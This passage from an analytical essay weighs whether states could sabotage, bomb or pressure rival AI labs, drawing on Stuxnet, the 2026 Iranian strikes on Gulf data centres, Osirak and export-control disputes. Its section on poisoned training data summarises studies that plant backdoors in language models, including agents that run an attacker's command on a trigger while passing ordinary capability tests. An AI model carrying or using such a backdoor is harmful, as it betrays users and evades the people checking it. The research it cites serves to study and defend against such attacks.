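Suppose a run should take 90 days and an attacker begins to damage it on day 40. Staff notice on day 60 and spend 10 days finding the cause. On day 70 they return to the checkpoint from day 40, which leaves 50 days of training, so the run ends on day 120. The attack delays the run by 30 days, 20 of them from spoiled training and 10 from diagnosis. Without checkpoints, the lab would have to start again on day 70 and would finish on day 160.

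The loss depends mostly on how quickly staff notice the damage. If they spot it after two days and diagnose it in three, the lab loses five days. If it starts on the first day and nobody notices until the last, the lab loses all 100 days of the run. Staff may also be unsure when the damage began and restart from an earlier copy to be safe. Returning to day 25 instead of day 40 would add 15 days to the loss, assuming the lab had kept a copy that old.

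Even a 100-day delay is well short of the six months Delaney uses as a measure of serious interference. If each attack caused a 30-day delay, a rival would need six successful attacks to reach six months, and the lab would probably get better at spotting them.

An open attack on power or cooling would stop the run at once, but the lab would lose little training because it could resume from its latest checkpoint after repairs. After an explosion cut the power at Iran's Natanz nuclear site in 2021, the nuclear analyst David Albright argued that the attackers' real aim was to break the machines inside, because power is easy to restore (Zetter, *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*). An outage would likewise hurt a lab much more if it ruined chips that the lab couldn't quickly replace.

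An open attack is also more dangerous for the attacker. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Few people would expect a nuclear response to a delayed AI model, but a Chinese planner couldn't rule it out.

### Delay and denial

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis sets out the case that sabotage only delays a lab. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that wants governments to prevent the development of smarter-than-human AI. Abecassis argues that labs track a model's performance so closely during pretraining that they could plausibly notice interference long before the run ends. They would then go back to the last good version. Attacks that destroy chips would have trouble reaching enough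 of them, because a lab's chips may be of different types and run by different operators, and staff can switch off the power to stop an attack from spreading.

He concludes that sabotage probably can't make the lab's project fail, as deterrence by denial requires. He reports that in two tabletop exercises, which he calls Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027, the United States and China commonly sabotage each other's AI projects in secret, and both projects continue at a slower pace. He had not yet come across a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even military strikes stopped AI development. He admits that the sample is small. The people who design and run such a game also strongly influence how much harm an attack does, so the results mostly reflect what informed people expect.

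The same is true of the worked example. If every 90-day run takes 120 days, the lab works at 75% of its normal pace for as long as the sabotage continues. To stop the lab, an attacker would have to destroy progress as fast as the lab made it. If both countries slow to 75%, the leader stays ahead, and a follower that needed four months to reach the leader's current position would need more than five.

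Hendrycks and colleagues are more optimistic about sabotage. They point out that training runs don't unfold identically each time and that their results are hard to predict even without bugs, which makes sabotage harder to detect. They say some attacks would severely disrupt a project while leaving few obvious signs of intrusion and causing little diplomatic fallout.

Labs can predict fairly well how quickly a model's errors should fall during pretraining, so a clearly slower fall would attract attention. They are much worse at predicting which abilities the finished model will have, and OpenAI conceded that its own perplexity scores were a poor guide to this. An attacker could therefore hide a missing ability more easily than a general slowdown, but would struggle to predict which abilities its interference would remove.

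Checkpoints also don't help if the lab never suspects sabotage. If sabotage spoils a large run that tests a promising new method, the researchers may conclude that the method doesn't work at that scale and drop it for a year. That loss could be far greater than 30 days. Labs can protect themselves by testing methods on smaller models first, because if a method works repeatedly on those and then fails on a large one, the researchers have reason to investigate the failure.

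The value of a delay also depends on how fast research is moving. If an intelligence recursion were running at ten times the ordinary pace, a 30-day interruption would set the lab back by about ten months of ordinary progress. A rival whose own recursion was a month behind could catch up in that time, but one without a recursion would gain only a month, which it could use to negotiate or prepare a harsher attack.

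### Stuxnet

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state sabotaging the training run of a leading AI model. The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The plant uses *centrifuges*, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the form of uranium needed for reactor fuel and bombs. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

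*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges there in late 2009 or early 2010, between 11% and 12% of the 8,692 installed at the peak. The paper draws on quarterly reports by international inspectors, which showed that Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 groups of centrifuges in one section of the plant.

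The centrifuges were already unreliable, which gave the attackers the kind of cover that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. Officials close to the inspectors said that up to 10% could fail in a normal year, or roughly 220 in three months. If Stuxnet broke about 1,000 within one quarter, that was between four and five times the normal number. The increase was large enough for outsiders to notice that something had gone wrong, but they couldn't tell what had caused it.

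An earlier version of the worm, apparently active by late 2007, attacked only some of the groups of centrifuges in a section. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) notes that this version could have damaged many centrifuges without breaking so many that the operators became suspicious. Someone sabotaging a training run would also have to limit the damage to stay hidden.

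Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, months after the centrifuge replacements. That November, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation said his staff's vigilance had prevented any harm. Six days later, the president admitted that software had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges. Governments and companies have reasons to play down such damage, so an attacker may struggle to learn how much it has done.

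Albright and colleagues judged that Stuxnet had failed if its purpose was to destroy every centrifuge in the plant. If it was meant to break a smaller number and slow Iran down without being noticed, it may have succeeded for a while. Iran's production of enriched uranium rose during the quarter when the centrifuges broke down, although it stayed far below what the machines were designed to produce.

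They updated their assessment in February 2011. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn quotes their conclusion that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and helped slow its expansion, but had not stopped the programme or even delayed the build-up of low-enriched uranium. According to Iran Times, they described many groups of centrifuges as shut down for months. They also inferred that destroying centrifuges by cyberattack may be harder than people commonly think.

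The loss may still have set Iran back, because it couldn't freely buy replacements. The same update estimated that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges of this type. With about 9,000 already in place, that would have left enough for 3,000 to 6,000 more, and replacing those lost to Stuxnet would have used between a sixth and a third of that reserve. The estimate proved too low, and by 2015 Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges installed.

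Later attacks included a fire and explosion in 2020 that destroyed about three-quarters of a newly opened centrifuge assembly plant, and the explosion that cut the power nine months later. In June 2025 Israel and the United States openly bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Albright and Faragasso, in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*, judged that this had set the programme back significantly. Covert sabotage had not ended the programme, but President George W. Bush reportedly backed the cyber campaign as the only way to prevent an Israeli air strike. For that purpose, a few months' delay may have been worthwhile.

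An AI lab differs from Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in several ways, most of which make the lab harder to hold back. It can restore damaged weights from a saved copy, whereas Iran had to replace broken centrifuges. Natanz was a single plant with nearly identical machines, but a lab may train at several sites, on different chips, and change its software often. An American lab can also buy new hardware much more easily than Iran could. A Chinese lab under American export controls is closer to Iran's position, so attacks that ruin chips would probably hurt it more.

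In one respect, though, a lab is more vulnerable than Iran was, because a lab that loses three months may lose its lead. Iran wasn't racing another country to enrich uranium, and it could still use whatever it had already enriched.

An older and less famous program, fast16, is closer to what a saboteur of AI would attempt. It was used in an attack in 2005 and altered the results of precise engineering and physics calculations, according to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*. SentinelOne, the security company that analysed it, thinks that small, systematic errors could have slowed research programmes or caused equipment to fail. The company also found signs that the United States may have written the program. The security expert Bruce Schneier is more confident in *Fast16 Malware* (2026), where he calls it almost certainly the work of a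 state, probably the United States, and says that it was used against Iran.

Neither account identifies a calculation that fast16 ruined, so fast16 is evidence of what a state was prepared to attempt but little evidence of how well the attempt worked. SentinelOne's analysis came more than twenty years after the attack, so the lack of a confirmed attack on an AI training run is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

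### Poisoned training data

Much of a language model's early training data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker might therefore plant harmful text without breaking into the lab's computers. Researchers call this *data poisoning*. They often study it by trying to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase.

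Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared in its prompt.

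With 100 poisoned documents, the attack didn't work reliably on any model. With 250, it worked on all four model sizes, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the poisoned text made up 0.00016% of the training data. Success depended much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the data.

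This result is worrying for labs, but it falls well short of showing that a state could cripple a leading model. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 77 times the size of the largest one tested. Producing gibberish is also an easy behaviour to plant, and a fairly harmless one. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, and that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen text into the training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that the study doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model secretly leak data. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor.

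Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built small AI agents that ran an attacker's command on the user's computer when a trigger appeared. The backdoor survived later training on clean data and worked better in larger models. In the most successful version, the smallest agent ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of the test requests, and the largest did so on 93%. However, the largest model had only 4 billion parameters, and the main tests used far more poisoned text than the 2025 study.

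Neither experiment would have delayed a lab, because the models worked normally when the trigger was absent. Such a backdoor would be of little use to a rival that only wanted more time, but it would appeal more to a government that wanted to spy on the model's users or disable the model in a crisis.

### Unsafe models and mistaken blame

Sabotage could leave a lab with a dangerous model it believes is safe. Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary capability tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor. An attacker trying only to make a model less capable might also weaken its safeguards by accident. The lab would see a slightly disappointing model, release it, and perhaps use it to help develop the next one.

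Sabotage could also harm the state behind it. If its companies distilled the model or its spies stole the weights, they might copy the hidden fault too. A government that attacked the lab because it feared losing control of AI could make that loss of control more likely, and it couldn't warn the lab about the fault without admitting the attack.

The other danger is that a government mistakes an accident for an attack. Training runs fail for ordinary reasons, and once governments have threatened to sabotage them, a failure at a bad moment will look suspicious. Spelling out the steps of escalation in advance, as Hendrycks and colleagues want, would help a government interpret an attack it had already identified, but not determine whether a failed run was an attack.

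Even when investigators find an intruder, they may blame the wrong country. Wildeford and Delaney note that advanced AI could imitate another state's coding style and ways of working. Russia, for example, could slow an American lab and leave evidence pointing to China. The intruder may not be working for a government. If an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face happened during a crisis, the lab might at first suspect a foreign intelligence service instead of another lab's AI.

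The uncertainty could last a long time, as it did at Natanz. Albright and colleagues had inspectors' reports, other researchers' analysis of the worm and about a year of hindsight, but they still couldn't rule out badly made centrifuges as the cause. If a leading American lab lost its largest training run during a confrontation over Taiwan, officials in Washington might have only days to decide whether China was responsible.

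## Attacking data centres, and threatening to

A missile strike on a data centre can't be mistaken for a software bug, so the attacker gives up secrecy. But it can destroy chips and buildings, which a lab can't restore from a saved copy. A government can also threaten a strike without carrying it out. It loses little by doing so if the other side gives way, but if the other side refuses, the government has to attack or back down in public.

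The location of a data centre matters a lot. The leading American labs do most of their training in the United States, where a strike would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power. But American companies also run data centres in countries without nuclear weapons, such as Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Iran attacked several of these data centres in 2026.

### The Gulf attacks

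The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two data centres in the UAE run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute's view that this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

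AWS divides each region into "availability zones", clusters of data centres with their own power and cooling, so that a region can keep running if one zone fails. The drones disabled two of the UAE region's three zones. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and, in some places, water damage from firefighting, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. Several large banks, two payment firms and a ride-hailing app had outages.

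The evidence for later attacks is more mixed. NewsGhana's *Iran Strikes Tech Infrastructure After Threatening Nvidia, Apple and Google* (2026) relays a Financial Times report of another strike in April, and TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports an Iranian claim from July.

| Date | Site | Event | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Two AWS zones, UAE | Direct drone hits | Amazon |
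| 1 March | AWS, Bahrain | Damage from a nearby strike | Amazon |
| 1 April | AWS, Bahrain | Second attack | An unnamed source, to the Financial Times; Bahrain confirmed a fire at a company it didn't name |
| 2 April | Oracle, Dubai | Alleged hit | Iranian state media |
| 3 April | Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | Threat | Iran's Revolutionary Guard |
| July | AWS, Bahrain | Alleged cruise missile strike | Iran's Revolutionary Guard |

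Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which made the whole region unavailable. In September, Amazon said it could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of the three UAE zones (Reuters, in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*). Most Bahrain customers had moved their work elsewhere in time. For those who hadn't, Amazon had "exhausted every option" to recover their data, and Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, describes the loss as permanent. Amazon's next update on Bahrain is due in early 2027, so the outage there will last at least eight months. If the July strike happened, it hit a region that was already out of service.

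The Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military work there. Amazon declined to comment. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said the more sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States, though some contractors' data might have been affected. Iran's stated reason was therefore the war it was already fighting, and it did not claim to be holding back anyone's AI.

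There is no public sign that the attacks interrupted the training of a leading model. Amazon listed only general services as disrupted, such as storage, databases and rented servers. Stargate UAE, the big AI site that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi, had not yet opened. So the Gulf attacks are good evidence that a state is willing to bomb a data centre, and of how long one stays closed afterwards, but they didn't test whether bombing can stop a lab.

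### Data centres as hostages

In March Tasnim, a news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guard, published a list of American technology companies' sites in the Gulf and Israel and called them Iran's "new targets", according to The New Republic's *Iran to Target Tech Companies Like Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. At the end of the month the Guard said that, from 8 p.m. on 1 April, it would destroy a company's facilities in return for each further assassination in Iran, and it told employees to leave their workplaces. Ada Derana's *Iran threatens to target American tech firms if more leaders are killed* (2026) reports 17 companies on the list, and i24NEWS's *IRGC threatens strikes on US tech giants across the Middle East* reports 18. The second attack on Bahrain came on the day of the deadline.

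On 3 April a Guard general threatened Stargate UAE by name in a video, promising its "complete and utter annihilation" (TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). This time the threat was conditional on an American attack on Iran's power plants, according to Tom's Guide. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) argued that this was more than rhetoric, because Iran had already hit commercial data centres. It seems right that Iran was willing to attack the site. The site is also close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked by Iran during the war.

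The most sweeping threat came on 30 November, when Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that if Washington resumed the war, Iran could strike the data centres that American companies were building in the region. He said this would start an economic crisis worse than that of 1929. IBTimes UK's *Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century* notes that he named no sites. Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, points out that he gave no evidence for damage on that scale, that Gulf states have shown they can intercept missiles, and that the American AI industry doesn't depend on the Middle East alone. That article appeared in a Dubai newspaper, which has its own reasons to calm investors, but Rezaei's comparison with 1929 does need more support than he offered.

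It's hard to say whether any of this restrained Washington. American forces kept striking Iranian targets from time to time, in operations they called limited or defensive, so the threats didn't stop all attacks. The threats may have made a return to full-scale war less attractive, but so did many other things, including the blocked Strait of Hormuz.

Iran used these threats as leverage in a dispute over air strikes and assassinations, not to make a lab slow down. A rival that wanted to stop an American AI project would have to demand that the United States give up a possible lead in the most important technology of the period, a much larger concession than not attacking a power plant.

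### What a strike takes from a lab

Suppose a lab plans a three-month training run on five equal sites and an attacker destroys two of them before the run starts. The other three do three-fifths of the planned work each month, so the run takes five months (3 ÷ 0.6). It would take 3.75 months if the lab lost one site, 7.5 if it lost three, and 15 if it lost four. The attacker would have to destroy four of the five sites to reach Delaney's threshold of six months' delay, which means a run of nine months.

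The delay depends on when the attack happens and where the lab keeps its checkpoints. If the two sites are destroyed halfway through the run and the checkpoints are stored elsewhere, the remaining month and a half of work takes two and a half months, and the whole run takes four. If the only copies were in the destroyed buildings, the lab also loses the first half of the run, as some of Amazon's customers in Bahrain lost their data. Storing checkpoints in another region is a cheap way to prevent that loss.

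The lab can also switch chips from serving customers to training. Suppose that before the attack it used half of its computing power for customers, leaving the equivalent of two and a half sites for training, and that three sites survive the strike. If it cut its customers off entirely, it could use all three for training and finish the run slightly faster than planned. It would lose most of its income, but a lab that believed it was close to decisive capability might accept that, and its government might pay the bills.

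All of this assumes that the work can easily be split between sites. If a run needs tens of thousands of chips constantly exchanging data in one building, a single well-aimed strike could halt it until the lab prepared another. The attacker would have to know which building housed the run, and satellite images don't show that.

### How concentrated the targets are

The largest site by power on Epoch AI's list of large AI sites, Amazon's in New Carlisle, Indiana, accounts for only about 7% of the listed power. An attacker would have to destroy eight sites of that size to remove half of the total, and more than eight in practice, because most sites are far smaller. The list also probably covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity.

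So bombing a few buildings could not stop AI development in general, but a single lab is more vulnerable, especially if most of its chips are in one place. A company that lost a site like Colossus 2 in Memphis could not quickly rent as much computing power elsewhere.

Chip factories are a much narrower bottleneck than data centres. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and most of its leading factories are in Taiwan. The machines that print the finest circuits come from a single Dutch manufacturer, ASML. A new factory takes years to build, and more time to tune before enough of its chips work. A lab that loses a data centre can look for space in another, but chipmaking has no comparable spare capacity.

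However, an attack on the factories works slowly, because existing chips keep running. If deliveries stopped today, a lab that doubles its stock of chips every year would have about 6% fewer chips than planned after a month, 50% fewer after a year and 75% fewer after two. An attack would therefore barely affect a lab three months from decisive capability. It would seriously disrupt a race that still had years to run, but it would also harm makers of phones, cars and medical equipment, including those in China, and would probably lead to a war over Taiwan.

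### Burying and dispersing

Companies currently protect data centres with fences and guards, which keep out intruders but not missiles, as FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry’s vulnerability* notes. There is a reasonable case that putting the buildings underground to protect them from missiles would take too long and cost too much.

Excavating room for hundreds of thousands of chips would make a large site take considerably longer to build. A lab that paused to dig would lose its lead to a competitor that didn't. Much of the cooling equipment would have to stay on the surface to release the chips' heat, as would the power lines, and a rival could attack both. The rival would also see the digging and might strike before the bunker was finished.

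Each of these points has an answer. Pumps, fans and transformers are easier to replace than the chips, so an attack that destroys only the surface equipment may delay the lab by weeks instead of most of a year. The expense also looks smaller next to the price of the chips. The first gigawatt of Stargate UAE is to cost $30 billion. If the buildings made up $5 billion of that, doubling their cost would add about 17% to the total. The delay is harder to avoid, but a lab could keep using surface sites while it built protected ones.

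The UAE is now considering a mixture of these measures. It had planned a single 5-gigawatt campus of 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi, with Stargate UAE as the first phase. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, officials will probably spread most of it across the country. They are considering blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, interceptors, jamming equipment and putting some facilities underground. Only facilities with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, might go inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is progressing as planned. Reuters couldn't establish what the changes would cost or how long they would take.

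Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* (2026) presents this as a triumph for Iran. The newspaper is partisan, and "dismantle" is wrong because the project's first phase is going ahead. But the article makes a fair point about cost, because every separate site needs its own guards, cooling and defences.

Dispersal gives a lot of protection to a lab that can train across many sites. With 20 equal sites instead of five, losing two would lengthen the three-month run by only ten days. But spreading out a run slows the exchange of data between chips, and an enemy with hundreds of accurate missiles can hit more than two sites.

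How much protection a data centre needs depends on who might attack it. Concrete and interceptors may stop a few drones. Iran built its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain, and in 2025 the United States attacked it with its heaviest conventional bombs, which Israel didn't have. A buried data centre would likewise be fairly safe from a regional power but much less safe from the strongest militaries.

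### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. Historians still argue about whether the raid slowed Iraq's nuclear programme or hastened it.

Supporters of the raid argue that it closed the plutonium route and that Iraq still had no bomb ten years later. Critics reply that French technicians and international inspectors would have made it difficult to divert plutonium from Osirak, and that the attack convinced Saddam Hussein to pursue a weapon in earnest. According to figures cited by the political scientist Dan Reiter, a critic of the raid, the programme grew from about 400 scientists to 7,000.

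Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used newly available Iraqi sources and found some truth in both accounts. The raid led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but it also forced Iraq onto the slower and harder route of enriching uranium. The programme was inefficient, yet by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. Saddam's invasion of Kuwait ended the programme by bringing a war and then intrusive inspections, which Israel couldn't have counted on in 1981.

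An attack on a lab could have the same kind of effect. A government that had left AI to private companies might respond by funding its development, guarding it and hiding it. The United States already takes AI far more seriously than Iraq took the bomb before 1981, so an attack would have less room to increase its commitment, though it has much more money to add. Secrecy would be harder for a lab than it was for Iraq, at least while leading models need more chips than anyone can easily hide. A lab whose building burned down would still have its weights, its methods and most of its people, whereas Iraq had to start again on a different technology.

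Osirak is one of the cases in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), for which Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps gathered every instance they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. They found statistically that a state was more likely to attack, or consider it, when it had fought the other country before, when that country was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. Governments are more likely to attack or think about attacking when they feel especially threatened by that particular country getting the bomb.

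China and the United States fought each other in Korea and disagree about a great deal, so two of the three conditions hold whichever country hosts the leading lab. The other, that the host is an autocracy, holds only if the lab is Chinese. On this pattern, an American attack on a Chinese lab is more likely than a Chinese attack on an American one, which fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that a state might attack to preserve its monopoly.

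The comparison is seriously limited because Fuhrmann and Kreps studied targets that could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. They also counted serious consideration of an attack together with actual attacks, although states can consider an attack without carrying it out. American officials discussed striking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but the United States did not attack.

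### Yudkowsky's proposal

The public argument about bombing data centres began largely with *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an article in Time magazine in March 2023. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded MIRI and believes that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. He called for a worldwide ban on large training runs, including those by governments and armed forces. He also called for a limit on the computing power anyone could use, and for tracking of the chips. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster of chips, he wrote, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

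Many readers remembered only the air strike. Yudkowsky proposed it solely to enforce an international agreement whose members would also give up the technology. That is very different from a rival bombing a lab so that its own lab can catch up. A country that kept to the agreement would know its terms in advance and have no reason to fear a strike.

One remaining difficulty with the proposal is that members might be "enforcing" the agreement against a country that never signed it. That country would see foreign powers attacking it for doing something it had never promised not to do. Yudkowsky accepted this, and wrote that the members should be prepared to run some risk of nuclear war, because he thought the alternative was extinction. Anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% instead of near certainty will weigh that risk quite differently.

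Two years later, Hendrycks and colleagues included physical attacks on data centres among the measures that rival states might take in their own interest, without a treaty. Iran was the first to carry out such attacks, though it has never claimed to be preventing superintelligence.

### When a nuclear power would believe the threat

Suppose the host would lose 10 units by stopping the lab and 20 from a strike on its data centres. It should give way only if it thinks the strike is more than 50% likely. The rival would therefore have to persuade a nuclear power that a strike is more likely than not, even though carrying it out might ruin the rival too, and few governments could do that in peacetime.

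Nuclear weapons don't deter every conventional attack on the states that have them. Ukraine has repeatedly struck targets deep inside Russia, India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes in May 2025, and Iran has fired missiles at Israel, which almost everyone believes to be nuclear-armed. None of these attacks brought a nuclear reply, though in all three cases the two sides were already at war or in an acute military crisis. Washington would also struggle to convince anyone that it would start a nuclear war over one data centre in Indiana, but it has many other ways to retaliate.

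A threat to attack an American site is more credible in such a crisis, because the rival has already accepted some of the losses that come with fighting. It is also more credible if the rival's leaders clearly believe their country's survival depends on stopping the lab. Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), described another option, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would not choose to start a catastrophic war can still make one slightly more likely, for example by putting missile forces on alert, and leave the other side to decide how much of that risk to bear. With AI, the drawback is that the risk would have to continue for as long as the lab kept working.

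Sites in third countries are the easiest to threaten. Iran was able to hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the UAE without striking American soil. Because the United States was already bombing Iran, nobody can tell how it would have responded to those attacks alone. For now, these sites matter much less to the leading labs than the ones in Indiana or Tennessee. This would change if the UAE built all 5 gigawatts of its planned data centre capacity, roughly five times the power of the New Carlisle site, and a lab depended on it for training.

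The governments of such countries have more to lose from a strike than the companies do, and they can complain to Washington in private. *伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉* (文, 2026) quotes Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London, who thinks Rezaei's November warning was meant for Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Doha as well as Washington. He thinks Iran wanted the three Gulf governments to talk the United States out of attacking again.

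## Pressing the host government

A government that fears a foreign lab can also complain to the host state, which has authority over the lab. Only the host can lawfully send inspectors into the company's buildings, order it to pause or take it over. Pressing the host to use those powers is compellence, because the rival wants the host to change course. The host would have to act against a company that makes it richer and perhaps stronger.

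### What a rival could ask for

"Do something about this company" could mean at least five different demands.

| Demand | What the host would have to do | How the rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| A halt | Order the lab to stop a training run or a line of research | Only with inspectors or spies |
| Inspection | Let foreign or international inspectors into data centres | Through the inspectors themselves |
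| A share of access | Guarantee that the rival can use the lab's models | By using them |
| A promise about use | Undertake not to use AI to threaten the rival's survival | It can't, until the host is strong enough to break the promise |
| A say in the rules | Negotiate testing standards or limits on AI | The text is public, but compliance needs inspection |

A halt is the hardest demand for the host to accept, and it is hard to check from outside. Access is much easier for the host to grant, because the lab wants customers anyway. Access would satisfy a government that mainly fears dependence on a foreign company, but not one that worries about models the lab keeps for itself.

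The promise is the easiest assurance to give, but also the easiest to doubt. Patell and Guest call such a public pledge "tying hands", because it raises the penalty for going back on one's word. They doubt the penalty would be high enough, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival, but the most effective versions may need technology that doesn't exist yet.

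Proponents argue that the United States would reassure an adversary for its own benefit, to make a preventive war less likely, rather than as a concession. During the Cold War, it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of the best chance of winning. With a private lab, it is also unclear who can make promises on the lab's behalf.

### How the United States changed ASML's sales

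The closest precedent for changing a foreign company's conduct through its host government is American pressure on the Netherlands over ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, but its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can also make fairly advanced chips, with more effort. The United States wanted to keep the best machines of both types away from Chinese chipmakers.

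In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. According to a Reuters investigation published in January 2020, American officials first looked into blocking the sale themselves, but the machine contained too few American parts for US law to apply, so they lobbied the Dutch government. When the prime minister, Mark Rutte, visited the White House in July 2019, they gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. The Dutch government soon decided not to renew the licence. ASML has never supplied an EUV machine to China, according to UA.News' *Netherlands rejects US attempt to restrict ASML sales to China*.

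In 2023 the Netherlands also introduced controls on some DUV machines. The following January, ASML told investors that it didn't expect licences to ship its most advanced DUV machines to China that year. Mint's *US-China tech war* reports that ASML estimated the loss at 10% to 15% of its core equipment sales in China.

So the United States changed the company's conduct twice in about five years. But it had asked ASML to give up only some sales of certain machines in one country, and the company could keep building and improving them. In 2025 ASML still earned about €10.8 billion of its €32.7 billion revenue (33%) in China, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The Netherlands also relies on the United States for its defence. A rival that wanted Washington to stop a lab would be asking for much more, and the United States depends on such a rival much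 less than the Netherlands depends on the United States.

A third American demand, that allies adopt American limits on selling and servicing DUV machines in China, is going badly. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in April 2026, would give allies 150 days to comply. If they didn't, the United States would impose its own rules on their companies' equipment. ASML's chief financial officer has warned that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14% to 15%, or nearly €5 billion based on 2025 revenue.

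Washington has also pressed ASML directly. In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the company's executives that an EUV machine might be operating in China, which ASML denied (Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*).

On 26 November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Citing Reuters, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) reports that he is working with the European Commission, Germany and France to stop the US bill to curb ASML's sales, and that the European Union may consider countermeasures if it passes. Ma writes for a Chinese state newspaper, which has an interest in the dispute, but Sjoerdsma's opposition is well documented.

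Even if the Dutch gave in, China would feel the effects slowly. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory chip makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories' output of working chips would decline within 12 to 18 months. A pressure campaign that started today would not affect a model that a lab will finish next spring.

### China's controls on rare earths

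China's best-tested means of pressure is its control of minerals. Rare earths are 17 metallic elements used in magnets, electronics and weapons. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) puts China's share of the world's refining capacity at about 70%, while Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) puts its share of refining at more than 90%.

In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths. In October it added five more and, for the first time, claimed authority over goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift points out that the United States had long used the same method on semiconductors.

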